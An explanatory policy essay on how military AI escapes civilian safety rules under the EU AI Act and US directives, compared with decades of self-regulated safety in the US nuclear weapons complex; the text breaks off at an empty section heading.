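# Safety oversight of military AI that is exempt from civilian rules

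## Why military systems are exempt from civilian safety rules

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and intelligence services use to search drone footage, propose targets, steer weapons and defend networks. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), a survey of digital law by the European think tank CFG, reports that the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran. Such software can fail as civilian software does, for instance by misreading an image or behaving oddly in conditions its makers never tried, and in war a failure can kill. AI safety laws nevertheless tend to exempt military systems, so defense ministries review their own.

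The United States once treated its nuclear weapons plants in much the same way. For more than four decades, the agencies that made the weapons also judged the safety of the plants, until 1988, when Congress created an outside board that could advise the agencies but not give them orders. This history provides a long record of how self-review works inside a defense agency and what an outsider can add.

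### What an exemption removes

A national security exemption is a clause that takes military, defense or intelligence systems out of a law's scope. The clause may remove the safety standard a system has to meet, the reviewer outside the operator's control who checks whether it does, or the publication of the result to citizens and legislators. An agency can lose one of these and keep the others. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon had a newly updated directive on autonomous weapons and an internal process for approving them, but officials repeatedly declined to share anything about specific weapons in that process. People outside the Pentagon therefore could not tell which weapons it had reviewed.

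An exemption usually leaves an activity under self-regulation, which means the body that runs it also sets and enforces its safety rules. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated itself when it made nuclear weapons under its own safety rules. A regulator is an outside body that can set binding rules and enforce them by permits, orders or fines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has overseen civilian nuclear power in the United States since 1975, can refuse a power plant its license. An advisory body can investigate and recommend but cannot order or punish. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Safety Board), created in 1988, is an advisory body; the Secretary of Energy must answer its formal recommendations but may reject them. A regulator or an advisory body can supply independent review, meaning safety review by people whom the operator does not appoint, pay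 or direct.

### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, and national authorities can fine offenders up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. High-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. Article 2(3) exempts military systems from all these rules. According to the text in the legal archive AGORA, it excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity markets or uses them.

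"Exclusively" here refers to the purpose a system is used for, not to who made it, who owns it or what it was designed to do. A private contractor's system can therefore be exempt, and an army's system can fall under the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short public summary, imprecisely describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defense or national security purposes. Under the Act's own text, a program designed for supermarkets is exempt when an army uses it for military purposes.

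Suppose a company builds a face-recognition program for an army, which uses it to control entry to a base. The EU AI Act does not apply. Then the national police borrow the program for a weekend to scan a crowd. Under Recital 24, the official explanation of the Act's military exemption, the Act covers even temporary use for law enforcement. The police have to make sure the program complies because they are using it for a nonmilitary purpose. When the program returns to the base on Monday, it is exempt again. If the company later markets the program to both armies and police forces, the company has to comply from the start, though the army's own use stays exempt.

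This scheme is weakest when a military system is borrowed for civilian use. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says that a check at the moment of crossing comes too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected their data or trained their model. Such crossings already happen. CFG gives the example of Gotham, a data-analysis platform from the US company Palantir, which is used by French intelligence, German state police forces, the EU police agency Europol and the EU border agency Frontex. The same product can be in or out of the Act's scope depending on which agency uses it and the purpose it gives.

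How much the exemption covers in practice is disputed. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that it conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the Court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. EU law applies once a state involves private companies in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" and so disregards that distinction. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many suppliers will use the exemption, since one that serves both soldiers and police would have to maintain compliant and noncompliant versions of the same product. That prediction is weaker for a supplier whose military sales alone can pay for a separate version. According to eucrim, the European Commission stressed in its 2025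 guidelines on banned practices that authorities should read the exclusions narrowly.

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI called the Framework Convention. Article 3 excludes national defense and lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify, because the same organization's older European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion. The AI treaty partly compensates by referring to states' existing human rights obligations, so a government that harms people through an exempt system can still be held responsible in court. However, such a court usually hears a case after the harm has happened, whereas a safety reviewer examines a system before anyone relies on it.

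### The exemption in US federal rules

In the United States, the comparable clause is in White House rules that Vought (2025) issued as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises government agencies on the president's behalf. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21, requires agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people, and to stop using it where they cannot adequately reduce the risk. The memorandum exempts AI that serves as "a component of a National Security System", a legal category that includes intelligence, military command and weapons systems.

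The exemption depends on the type of system, not the department that uses it. An AI tool that helps the Pentagon with ordinary office work can still fall under M-25-21, while one inside a weapon does not. According to a footnote, national security systems fall under "other policy," such as the Pentagon's own AI strategy and its directive on autonomous weapons. Exempt systems are therefore still held to a standard, but one written by their operator. Other large agencies must list their most important AI uses in a public strategy, but another footnote exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum's definition of an agency also omits sites that the government owns but contractors run, including laboratories that do defense research and production. Most of the plants and laboratories that make and maintain US nuclear weapons are such sites.

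The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the presidential document governing the exempt systems in late 2026. President Trump signed it on June 5, 2026, and it rescinded and replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its accompanying guidance. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster. They must also test the systems they adopt and ensure they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Commanders and agency heads remain answerable for lawful use. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year.

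The White House left much of the substance for later documents. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems the same time, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in exempt systems. President Trump re-established that committee, an interagency body, the same month (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The new policy should match the civilian rules of M-25-21 as far as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". Standard testing methods were due within 120 days. Two White House officials were to review them before publication "where appropriate", and every reviewer in this process works for the president.

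Observers disagree about whether NSPM-11 loosens or tightens control of AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) faults it for lacking a framework like the one that accompanied NSM-25, which prohibited certain uses, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing risk. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) instead describes the June directives as a turn toward a more "custodial" stance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Much of the disagreement can be resolved by separating the rules for suppliers from the rules for agencies. NSPM-11 tightens the government's control over its suppliers, but it withdrew the earlier prohibitions on the government's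 own agencies before a successor policy existed.

### The reasons for exemption and the replies

Secrecy is the most familiar reason. A report on how a targeting program fails also shows an enemy how to defeat it. If testers find that the program cannot recognize a tank under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who reads the report can cover its tanks with that netting. Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak, even if that reader is an inspector with a security clearance.

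Critics answer that officials invoke national security even when no enemy is involved. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes BOSCO, a program Spain uses to decide who receives help with electricity bills. The civil society group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused on national security grounds. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to grant access. Serbia's government gave the same reason when it denied the country's equality commissioner access to an algorithm for social benefits. These cases show that governments extend the security claim to welfare programs, but they do not show that the claim is false for weapons. For a weapon, the netting problem is a strong argument against publication but a much weaker one against outside review, because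 a reviewer can hold a clearance and report in secret, as military engineers and contractors already do.

One argument for the exemption is that civilian review could delay military AI and leave soldiers with worse tools than their opponents have. Adversaries won't wait for another country's regulator to finish its review, and AI models improve so fast that software might be obsolete by the end of a year-long approval. In NSPM-11, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight.

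Yet the same administration also wanted civilian agencies to move quickly. Vought told them to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" but kept the minimum practices and the duty to stop using unsafe AI, which suggests that haste alone does not require an exemption. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, reads NSPM-11 itself as requiring both speed and safeguards in his half of a commentary with Horowitz. The urgency argument is strongest during a war, when a commander needs a software fix within days, and much weaker for a system that spends years in development.

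Defenders of the exemption also argue that civilian inspectors may lack the specialist knowledge to review military systems. An inspector who knows hiring software or medical devices may not know how jamming, smoke or a deceptive enemy affects a sensor, and so may demand the wrong fixes. Armed forces also already have their own rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defense systems face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX doubted that these standards are enough for systems that keep changing after delivery and so need continuous monitoring.

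The military also no longer holds all the relevant knowledge. Nguyen observes that US national security agencies depend on computing infrastructure and models that private companies built and the government cannot replicate. Officers understand the battlefield, but commercial laboratories hold much of the knowledge about how large models behave and fail. A competent review needs both kinds of knowledge, which is a reason not to make the regulator purely civilian or purely military.

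The EU officially bases its exemption on state sovereignty. Its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and Recital 24 adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The American argument is based on the chain of command. Voters elect a president, who commands the forces, and officers answer to their superiors for what their systems do. Under this argument, a regulator that could ground a weapon would have a veto over national defense that voters had not given it.

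CFG replies that European states have weakened the claim that military AI is a national matter by buying and developing it together. NATO acquired a version of Maven, Palantir's targeting system, in 2025. International humanitarian law applies to such systems but has no provisions tailored to algorithms that help choose targets, and states have shown little interest in writing any. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed the closing document. The United States and China did not. About 60 governments had endorsed its predecessor in 2024. The treaty argument rules out oversight of the French army's AI by the EU, but not by a French body outside the defense ministry.

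Horowitz supports keeping commanders accountable but warns that this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. Nguyen, in the same commentary, wants Congress to set the limits in law so that the executive does not decide alone what counts as lawful use. The objection to an unelected veto applies to a regulator but not to an advisory body, because a commander can reject the body's advice and remains in command and answerable for the decision.

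## How the nuclear weapons complex regulated its own safety

The weapons complex consists of the plants and laboratories that make, maintain and dismantle US nuclear weapons and store the resulting waste. It began in 1942 with the Manhattan Project, the US Army Corps of Engineers' secret wartime program to build an atomic bomb. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a history the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with that board, Offenhauer (2009) traces two lasting practices to those years.

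The army hired private companies to build and run the plants, and these companies employed about seven-eighths of the project's 44,000 workers. The government has owned the plants and contractors have run them ever since. The army also regulated its own safety, with no outside agency checking its decisions. A small group of specialists in radiation protection shared the little that was then known about it, the companies added their experience from chemical plants, and people at each site had wide leeway in applying the advice.

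### The double mandate of 1946

After the war, Congress debated whether the army should keep control of atomic energy and chose a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over in January 1947. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC responsible for both producing weapons material and making that production safe, so the producer still judged its own safety, as it had under the army.

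Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a firmer mandate for production than for safety. It "authorized and directed" the AEC to produce fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, and required the president to set the quantity at least once a year. On safety, Congress only authorized the AEC to issue such standards as it "may deem necessary or desirable". The AEC therefore had a production target every year but no comparable target for safety.

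The act did provide ways to enforce safety rules. Every production contract had to require the company to accept frequent inspections by AEC employees and follow the AEC's safety regulations. Anyone who willfully broke a safety regulation or order issued under the act faced a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both. The AEC could also ask a court to stop a violation. A lack of legal power alone therefore cannot explain the weak enforcement that followed.

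Congress also gave the AEC control over what outsiders could learn. The act treated all data on making atomic weapons and producing fissionable material as secret unless the AEC decided publication was safe. Contractors had to keep such data from anyone the Federal Bureau of Investigation had not investigated. The main outside overseer was a joint committee of 18 members of Congress, which the AEC had to keep "fully and currently informed". According to Offenhauer, that committee eventually championed commercial nuclear power.

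Soon after the AEC took over the complex, it set up a Safety and Industrial Health Advisory Board, made up mostly of outside experts, to survey it. *Ideas for Improving the Department of Energy's Safety Management of Nuclear Facilities* (DiNunno, 2001), a paper by a member of the Safety Board, describes the advisers' 1948 findings. The advisers praised the safety record that the AEC had inherited but warned that nobody could measure injuries that take years to appear. They found that some executives at the AEC and its contractors did not fully accept their responsibility for safety or did not know how to carry it out. They also warned that continuing to dispose of waste in the existing ways would cause the gravest problems.

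Neither the AEC nor its senior scientific committee thought the problems raised in the warning were serious enough for a major effort, and the AEC made only minor adjustments. The 1946 act let the AEC appoint whatever advisers it wanted, and nothing required it to answer them. By the 1980s the waste that had worried the board was again a major source of controversy.

### How a safety order was made and applied

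The agency's own safety staff usually drafted the safety rules for weapons plants, which were issued as "orders", directives or chapters in an internal manual. The staff did not have to publish a draft or invite comments, either for a new rule or for a later change. For its first twelve years the AEC mostly used its safety experts as advisers to production managers. In 1959 it gathered them into an Operational Safety Division, which reviewed practices at the plants and made its findings available to the commissioners. DiNunno calls this the first forceful federal effort to bring safety into the contractors' production programs.

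The production side could still delay a rule. The Department of Energy (DOE) took over the complex in 1977. In *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that the safety staff needed the agreement of the program offices, which ran the work that a rule would affect. Disputes with those offices had delayed some safety orders for as long as four years.

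After the staff issued an order, the agency wrote it into the contract of the company that ran the plant, and the company had to put it into daily practice. Each contractor had its own guidance and internal procedures for doing this, according to the National Academies, so the same order could lead to different practices at different plants.

Contractors were used to working by their own standards. Offenhauer reports that they tended to see the orders in their contracts as "goals" to reach over time. This attitude persisted after the Cold War. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, found in *Cleanup Worker Protection at the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1993) that many managers saw worker safety orders as "policy" and not as legally enforceable commands. They took environmental laws more seriously, because breaking one could bring fines, embarrassment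 and perhaps prosecution. Many of the orders were also vague, so contractors could decide what counted as compliance.

The government was responsible for checking compliance, but the AEC had too few technically qualified people to inspect the plants. Under DOE, the safety staff at some field offices reported to the officials responsible for production. At others, they reported to the head of the office, who was also responsible for production. GAO found that inspectors handled some violations in "an extremely casual manner", without setting a deadline for repairs or confirming that they were made. Inspectors also put hazards that clearly endangered workers in a category meant for trivial faults such as poor record-keeping, so the contractor did not have to post a notice, meet a deadline or face a follow-up visit.

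A complaint from Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made warhead parts, illustrates the conflict. An employee told a supervisor about a badly installed filter on a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material. Three days later a check found contamination around it. DOE looked into the filter, but according to GAO it never investigated the more serious charge that the supervisor had let the hazard continue so as not to interrupt production. DOE replied that it had investigated and found no serious hazard.

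If an inspector did establish a breach, the agency had little means or wish to punish it. It could cancel the contract, but Offenhauer notes that the AEC depended on its contractors to meet its production goals, so the threat was weak. Later evidence suggests that fees were not used to punish contractors either. In 1991 the contractor at Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington State, received an award fee of almost $5 million despite repeated failures to protect workers from waste tank vapors. An internal DOE memorandum, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that the site could have expected fines of up to $70,000 a day if the federal workplace safety regulator had had authority there.

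The informal process for writing orders also made penalties harder to impose. In a letter to the Safety Board, the Department of Energy (1991) concluded that fines under a 1988 nuclear liability law would best rest on standards that had gone through public notice and comment, which its orders had not. GAO's 1999 testimony, *Nuclear Safety*, reported that many safety requirements were still in orders and contracts. DOE had fewer ways to make contractors comply with these than with formal rules.

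In March 1979, DOE issued Order 5481.1, which required a safety analysis for each nuclear facility, meaning a study of what could go wrong and what would prevent it. By 1981 the government had been conducting such studies for nearly ten years, yet GAO found that DOE would not finish many of those for older plants until the end of the decade. Field offices used different methods, and at several sites the existing "hazard analysis" was only someone's opinion on whether a hazard existed. Some finished studies missed extremely serious dangers. GAO testified in 1988 that DOE itself approved the studies, mainly through its field offices.

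DOE answered that work on the studies was thorough and costly, with $5 million committed at one Oak Ridge plant alone, and that every facility had already undergone some form of hazard review. But a DOE official responsible for the program told GAO that without the finished studies, the department did not know what hazards many of its facilities contained or how serious they were.

DOE's best defense was its injury record, which GAO accepted was equal to or better than that of most industries. That record is evidence of good everyday protection, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of rare accidents or slow contamination. The 1948 advisers had expressed the same reservation about the record the AEC inherited.

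### Civilian reactors under the same agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating them. Congress required a license for every commercial nuclear facility to keep public control over private owners. It did not require licenses for weapons plants, which the government already owned. This treated government ownership as a form of control, although private companies ran the plants day to day.

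At first the difference mattered little, because civilian reactors and weapons plants were reviewed in much the same way. A small AEC staff reviewed civilian designs one by one, relying on expert consensus rather than clear written standards. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of scientists that advised the AEC, assessed every proposed power reactor and periodically reviewed the reactors that made weapons material.

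Licensing gradually made the two systems more different. To grant or refuse a license, the AEC needed standards it could defend in public, and it began to issue them as binding regulations after inviting comments. The first, in 1962, covered where a company could build a reactor. If a utility broke the rules, the AEC could suspend its license or refuse to renew it. In 1961 the AEC had separated its regulators from its operating divisions and placed them under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. Licensing also required more regulatory staff, especially once utilities had 52 reactors on order in November 1966.

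Licensing also involved people outside the AEC. A 1957 law required a public hearing on every reactor application, and courts could review the AEC's licensing decisions. Early hearings mostly helped the industry win local acceptance, but by the early 1970s opponents were using them to question safety, delay construction and raise costs. The civilian record therefore gave some support to the fear that civilian procedures would slow military work, which is still an argument for exempting military AI.

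Weapons plants never went through the formal licensing process, so they had no license that could be revoked and no hearings at which neighbors could object. DiNunno mentions one partial link between the two systems. After 1961, the AEC's regulatory staff conducted "parallel reviews" of the government's own development reactors and reported their conclusions to the commissioners.

### Why the 1974 law left the weapons side alone

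By the early 1970s many people thought the AEC was too close to the industry it regulated. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose committee handled the bill to break up the agency, said it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and moved its civilian regulatory staff and their existing rules to the new NRC. A second new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), took over the weapons complex and the responsibility for its safety.

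Ribicoff's argument applied at least as well to the weapons plants, where the agency that judged safety was itself the producer. Congress did not extend the reform to them, most likely because the pressure for it came from the civilian side. Licensing hearings had given critics of power reactors a place to be heard and a record to attack. Critics of the weapons plants had neither, so the exemption helped to hide problems that might have led Congress to end it. According to Offenhauer, the main weapons issue to attract public attention before the mid-1980s was fallout from above-ground tests, and that concern subsided after a 1963 treaty banned them.

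Congress could move the civilian regulators to a new agency because the Atomic Energy Commission had already separated them from its operating staff. The weapons side had internal safety staff but no licensing system to move.

Secrecy and urgency were the more familiar reasons for self-regulation. *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, in the magazine Resources, attributes the arrangement to the urgency and nature of the weapons mission. In 1981, GAO auditors wrote that an outside regulator would be the surest way to make oversight independent and win public confidence, but they did not recommend one because of classified information and the difficulty of access to weapons plants. They instead proposed that Congress have the NRC review a limited number of DOE facilities and report within a year. DOE strongly disagreed even with this proposal.

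The 1974 law may have left the weapons plants with less outside scrutiny than before. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards moved to the NRC and focused almost entirely on commercial plants. The law gave the NRC authority over a few government sites, including certain long-term stores of highly radioactive waste, but not over weapons production.

Three years later, Congress replaced ERDA with DOE in response to the energy crisis that followed the 1973 oil embargo. The new department focused mostly on energy supplies. The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 required it to assure public health and safety but did not specify how. DOE often copied NRC standards into its internal orders, but without the licenses and hearings that went with them.

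The internal system had become weaker in at least one respect. GAO pointed out that the AEC's safety group had reported directly to the general manager, the agency's chief executive, while the division that covered most DOE facilities was several layers lower in the organization. The department also claimed that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from environmental laws. A federal court rejected that claim for hazardous waste in 1984, but DOE continued to regulate its own nuclear safety.

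### What the comparison can and cannot establish

Civilian nuclear power and the weapons complex come close to a natural experiment, in which similar subjects end up under different conditions without a researcher assigning them. Until 1974 the same agency supervised both under the same law, drawing on the same research and the same reactor committee. Many of the engineers who built the early civilian reactors had trained on naval or weapons projects. But after 1954, only the civilian side needed licenses.

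Reviews in the 1980s found the weapons side behind the civilian side on safety. A committee that examined DOE's reactors for the Secretary of Energy in 1981, under the engineer John Crawford, concluded that the department had not updated its policies to match new NRC requirements and lagged behind the commercial industry in setting clear training requirements for reactor operators. The National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) covered four reactors that made weapons material. Its committee, whose members were experienced in reactor safety, particularly in commercial and naval reactors, described "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors" (quoted in Offenhauer) and found that DOE relied almost entirely on those contractors to identify safety problems.

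Some of the gap had other causes. The weapons reactors were old. The newest at Hanford dated from 1963 and had a design life of 20 years. The AEC had built them at remote sites with filters to catch radioactive material, whereas commercial reactors had strong containment structures. The reactor committee had approved both designs, so the weapons reactors' lack of containment was an early engineering choice as well as a result of later self-regulation. Much of the complex also had no close civilian equivalent, since power companies did not machine plutonium or assemble explosives next to nuclear material. The comparison is much better for reactors than for the rest.

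Timing also matters, because the government ordered a large increase in weapons production in the early 1980s, just as new orders for civilian reactors had stopped. Busy weapons plants put off maintenance and upgrades. The pressure came from outside, but it fell on an agency that had to decide for itself how much production to give up for safety.

The comparison with civilian nuclear power does not show that licensing prevents serious accidents. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the licensed Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overheated, and about half of its core melted. It was the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although it caused no injuries and no major release of radiation. The plant's independent regulator, the NRC, spread alarm during the crisis by mistakenly warning that a hydrogen bubble might explode.

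After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC followed the advice of a presidential commission by stationing inspectors at every licensed site, and it put far more emphasis on operator training. The industry set up an institute to evaluate plants and share lessons. Two years after the accident, the Crawford committee found only "isolated corrective measures" at DOE's reactors. Some difference was natural because the accident happened at a civilian plant, but DOE also ran reactors and could have learned the same lessons.

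The civilian improvement had limits. By 1986 members of Congress were complaining that the industry had gone back to business as usual. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight accused the NRC of letting reactors run for years with known safety flaws and wrote that many observers thought the industry had captured the agency. That is an advocate's judgment, but capture is a real risk for any regulator that works with one industry for decades.

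In this comparison, licensing produced clearer rules, gave the agency a penalty it could use, and let outsiders force problems to be disclosed. The evidence does not establish how many accidents licensing prevented.

A program exempt from licensing could still be strict about safety. The navy's program for ship and submarine reactors also stayed with ERDA in 1974, outside the NRC. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover it had built a reputation for strict training, written standards and close direction of contractors, and the NRC took it as a model after Three Mile Island. Rickover's program had the technical staff and the determination to make its contractors follow the rules, which the managers of the weapons plants often lacked.

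## What went wrong at the weapons plants

The weapons complex had regulated its own safety for four decades when Congress began to examine the results in the mid-1980s. The best-documented failures occurred at five sites. At most of them, people inside the complex had measured or reported the hazard years before the public heard of it.

### Uranium dust at Fernald

The Feed Materials Production Center at Fernald, Ohio, began processing uranium for weapons in 1951. It stood above an aquifer that supplied 2 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agrees to Uranium Plant Cleanup in Ohio*. In 1984 officials announced that about 300 pounds of mildly radioactive dust had escaped in four leaks that year, and DOE temporarily shut the plant in December.

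Those leaks were a tiny part of the total. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Plant's Radiation Exceeds Estimate* reported that by February 1989 DOE estimated the plant had released 297,000 pounds of uranium and 17,590 pounds of thorium since it opened. Offenhauer cites a higher figure from Senate hearings that began in 1985, which found that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the nearby river valley. The plant could not document where another 337 tons of a uranium compound had gone. The totals differ partly because they cover different materials and partly because the plant measured its releases badly. According to *Nuclear civil war in Ohio*, nobody monitored the air outside the plant for radioactivity until 1959, and the system installed then missed most of the uranium.

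The government had warnings. The contractor, National Lead of Ohio, at times told it about safety problems, and by 1981 sampling by the plant and the state had found raised uranium levels in several wells beyond the fence. But DOE officials told the company to keep producing without regard for environmental laws, according to an admission in court documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Facility's 1,000 Employees Face Bleak Prospects*.

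The National Academies' *IV. Conclusions and Recommendations* estimates that more than half of the particles the Fernald plant released into the air settled within five miles. The CDC's *Fernald Dosimetry Reconstruction Project* concluded in 1998 that the neighbors' largest radiation doses probably came from uranium and from radon, a radioactive gas that seeped from the plant's waste silos.

### Mercury at Y-12

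The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used mercury between 1950 and 1963 to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. The mercury ran under pressure through pumps, pipes and seals, and often dripped or spilled. Much of it reached East Fork Poplar Creek, which flows from the plant through the city.

At Y-12, 2.4 million pounds of mercury were "lost or unaccounted for", according to a history column from the Y-12 National Security Complex (2012), and some of it may never have left the plant. Many accounts, including Offenhauer's, mistakenly give that figure as the amount discharged. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 National Security Complex* (2019) estimates that 240,000 pounds went directly into the creek and that 2 million pounds were lost or missing from the plant's poorly kept records.

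ChemRisk's *Mercury Releases from Lithium Enrichment at the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant* (1999), an independent reconstruction for Tennessee's health department, found somewhat larger releases of about 280,000 pounds to the creek and 73,000 pounds to the air. A journal article, *History of mercury use and environmental contamination at the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant*, also counts the mercury that soaked into soil and rock, and puts the total loss at about 3% of the mercury used, or a little over 700,000 pounds.

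The plant's staff had regularly tested the creek for mercury since 1953, almost from the beginning, and ChemRisk thinks their record may be the longest of its kind in the world. To protect workers, managers monitored them for mercury, rotated them away from it, and in 1956 installed six-foot fans in one of the main buildings. The fans blew mercury vapor outdoors, and nobody routinely measured how much.

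In 1977 the contractor, Union Carbide, compiled a classified inventory of the missing mercury. The public learned of it only through people outside the plant's management. In December 1981 Stephen Gough, a biologist at the neighboring Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found high levels of mercury in plants beside the creek, according to EBSCO's *Mercury releases in Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. Eleven months later the state posted signs warning people not to eat the fish. The editor of a local newspaper, the Appalachian Observer, then discovered that the inventory existed and filed a freedom of information request. The request forced the government to release a censored version on May 17, 1983, according to Salem Press.

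In Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and some leaders in 1980s, part 1* (2012), a writer who had worked at the plant for 41 years cautions that later critics do not know all the reasons for the secrecy. One likely reason is that knowing the amount of mercury could have helped the Soviet Union estimate how much lithium, and so how many bombs, the plant could make. But the state's signs about the fish revealed no production figures, and the plant could have asked for the signs decades earlier.

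The delay mattered because people ate the fish. ChemRisk calculated that a child who ate about two meals a year of fish from the Clinch River or Poplar Creek in the mid to late 1950s probably took in more methylmercury than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers safe. That limit includes a wide safety margin, so exceeding it does not mean the child fell ill. Methylmercury is most dangerous before birth. ChemRisk was uncertain how many fetuses were at risk around a large reservoir downstream, but thought the number was "nearer to 100 than to 1,000".

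### Fires and a raid at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into warhead parts. Plutonium can ignite on contact with air, and in September 1957 some caught fire in a glove box in Building 771. The fire spread to the exhaust filters, which were supposed to keep plutonium inside, and contaminated smoke escaped. In 1969 a second fire broke out in another plutonium building. Offenhauer calls it "nearly catastrophic" and reports that it exposed workers and nearby residents to more radiation.

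DOE knew that the old buildings were a risk, because it had built Building 371 to replace them. The new building was meant to reduce workers' exposure and to protect the public in an earthquake or high winds. Peach, a senior GAO official, testified in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense Complex* (1987) that technical and design problems had kept it from ever becoming fully operational. Repairing it could have cost about $450 million, and DOE went on processing plutonium in the old buildings.

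Building 771 was still in use in 1988, thirty-one years after its fire. DOE closed it that autumn after three people were exposed to radioactive material, as Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* reported. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The case rested on environmental law, which outside agencies could enforce, rather than on DOE's own safety orders.

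### Waste tanks at Hanford

Hanford made plutonium and stored millions of gallons of leftover liquid waste in underground tanks. By 1987, some of the tanks had outlived their design life. Chemical reactions in the waste gave off hydrogen, which could explode if a tank's ventilation failed. Robert Alvarez, an aide to Senator John Glenn of Ohio, pointed out that a waste tank had blown up in 1957 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium site. That explosion forced 11,000 people to leave their homes.

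No tank exploded at Hanford, but John Mansfield, later a member of the Safety Board, told Offenhauer that people had known about the danger from gas in the tanks for nearly a decade before Congress took it up. One obstacle to dealing with it was that nobody had adequately analyzed the tanks' contents, so nobody could say which tanks were the most dangerous. In 1986, nearly forty years after the AEC's own advisers had warned about waste disposal, GAO found that Hanford had also been slow to identify its other waste sites and therefore could not assure regulators that it was managing the waste properly.

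### Reactors at Savannah River

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina made plutonium and was the country's only source of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of a nuclear weapon. If a reactor loses its normal coolant, an emergency system floods the core with water. That system can remove only so much heat, so a reactor running above that limit may melt even if the system works. According to a Senate report that Offenhauer quotes, four reactors there ran at power levels "substantially higher" than their emergency cooling could handle between 1979 and 1986.

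DOE began to reduce the reactors' power only in late 1986, when the National Academy of Sciences and a Senate committee were both examining them. GAO was also concerned that inspectors relied too heavily on visual checks to find cracks in the reactor vessels, a method that might not show how far a crack extended.

Du Pont, the chemical company that ran the site, described 30 serious reactor accidents in a 1985 memo. The public first learned the details when Congress released the memo on September 30, 1988.

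The plants were under pressure to keep running. Tritium decays by about 5% a year, so weapons need regular refills, and defense officials warned that a long shutdown would amount to unilateral disarmament. But deferring repairs did not protect the supply, because DOE had to stop tritium production for safety reasons in August 1988. By the time the Safety Board began work in 1989, all the major production facilities in the complex were shut down.

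### The reactor study and the GAO reports

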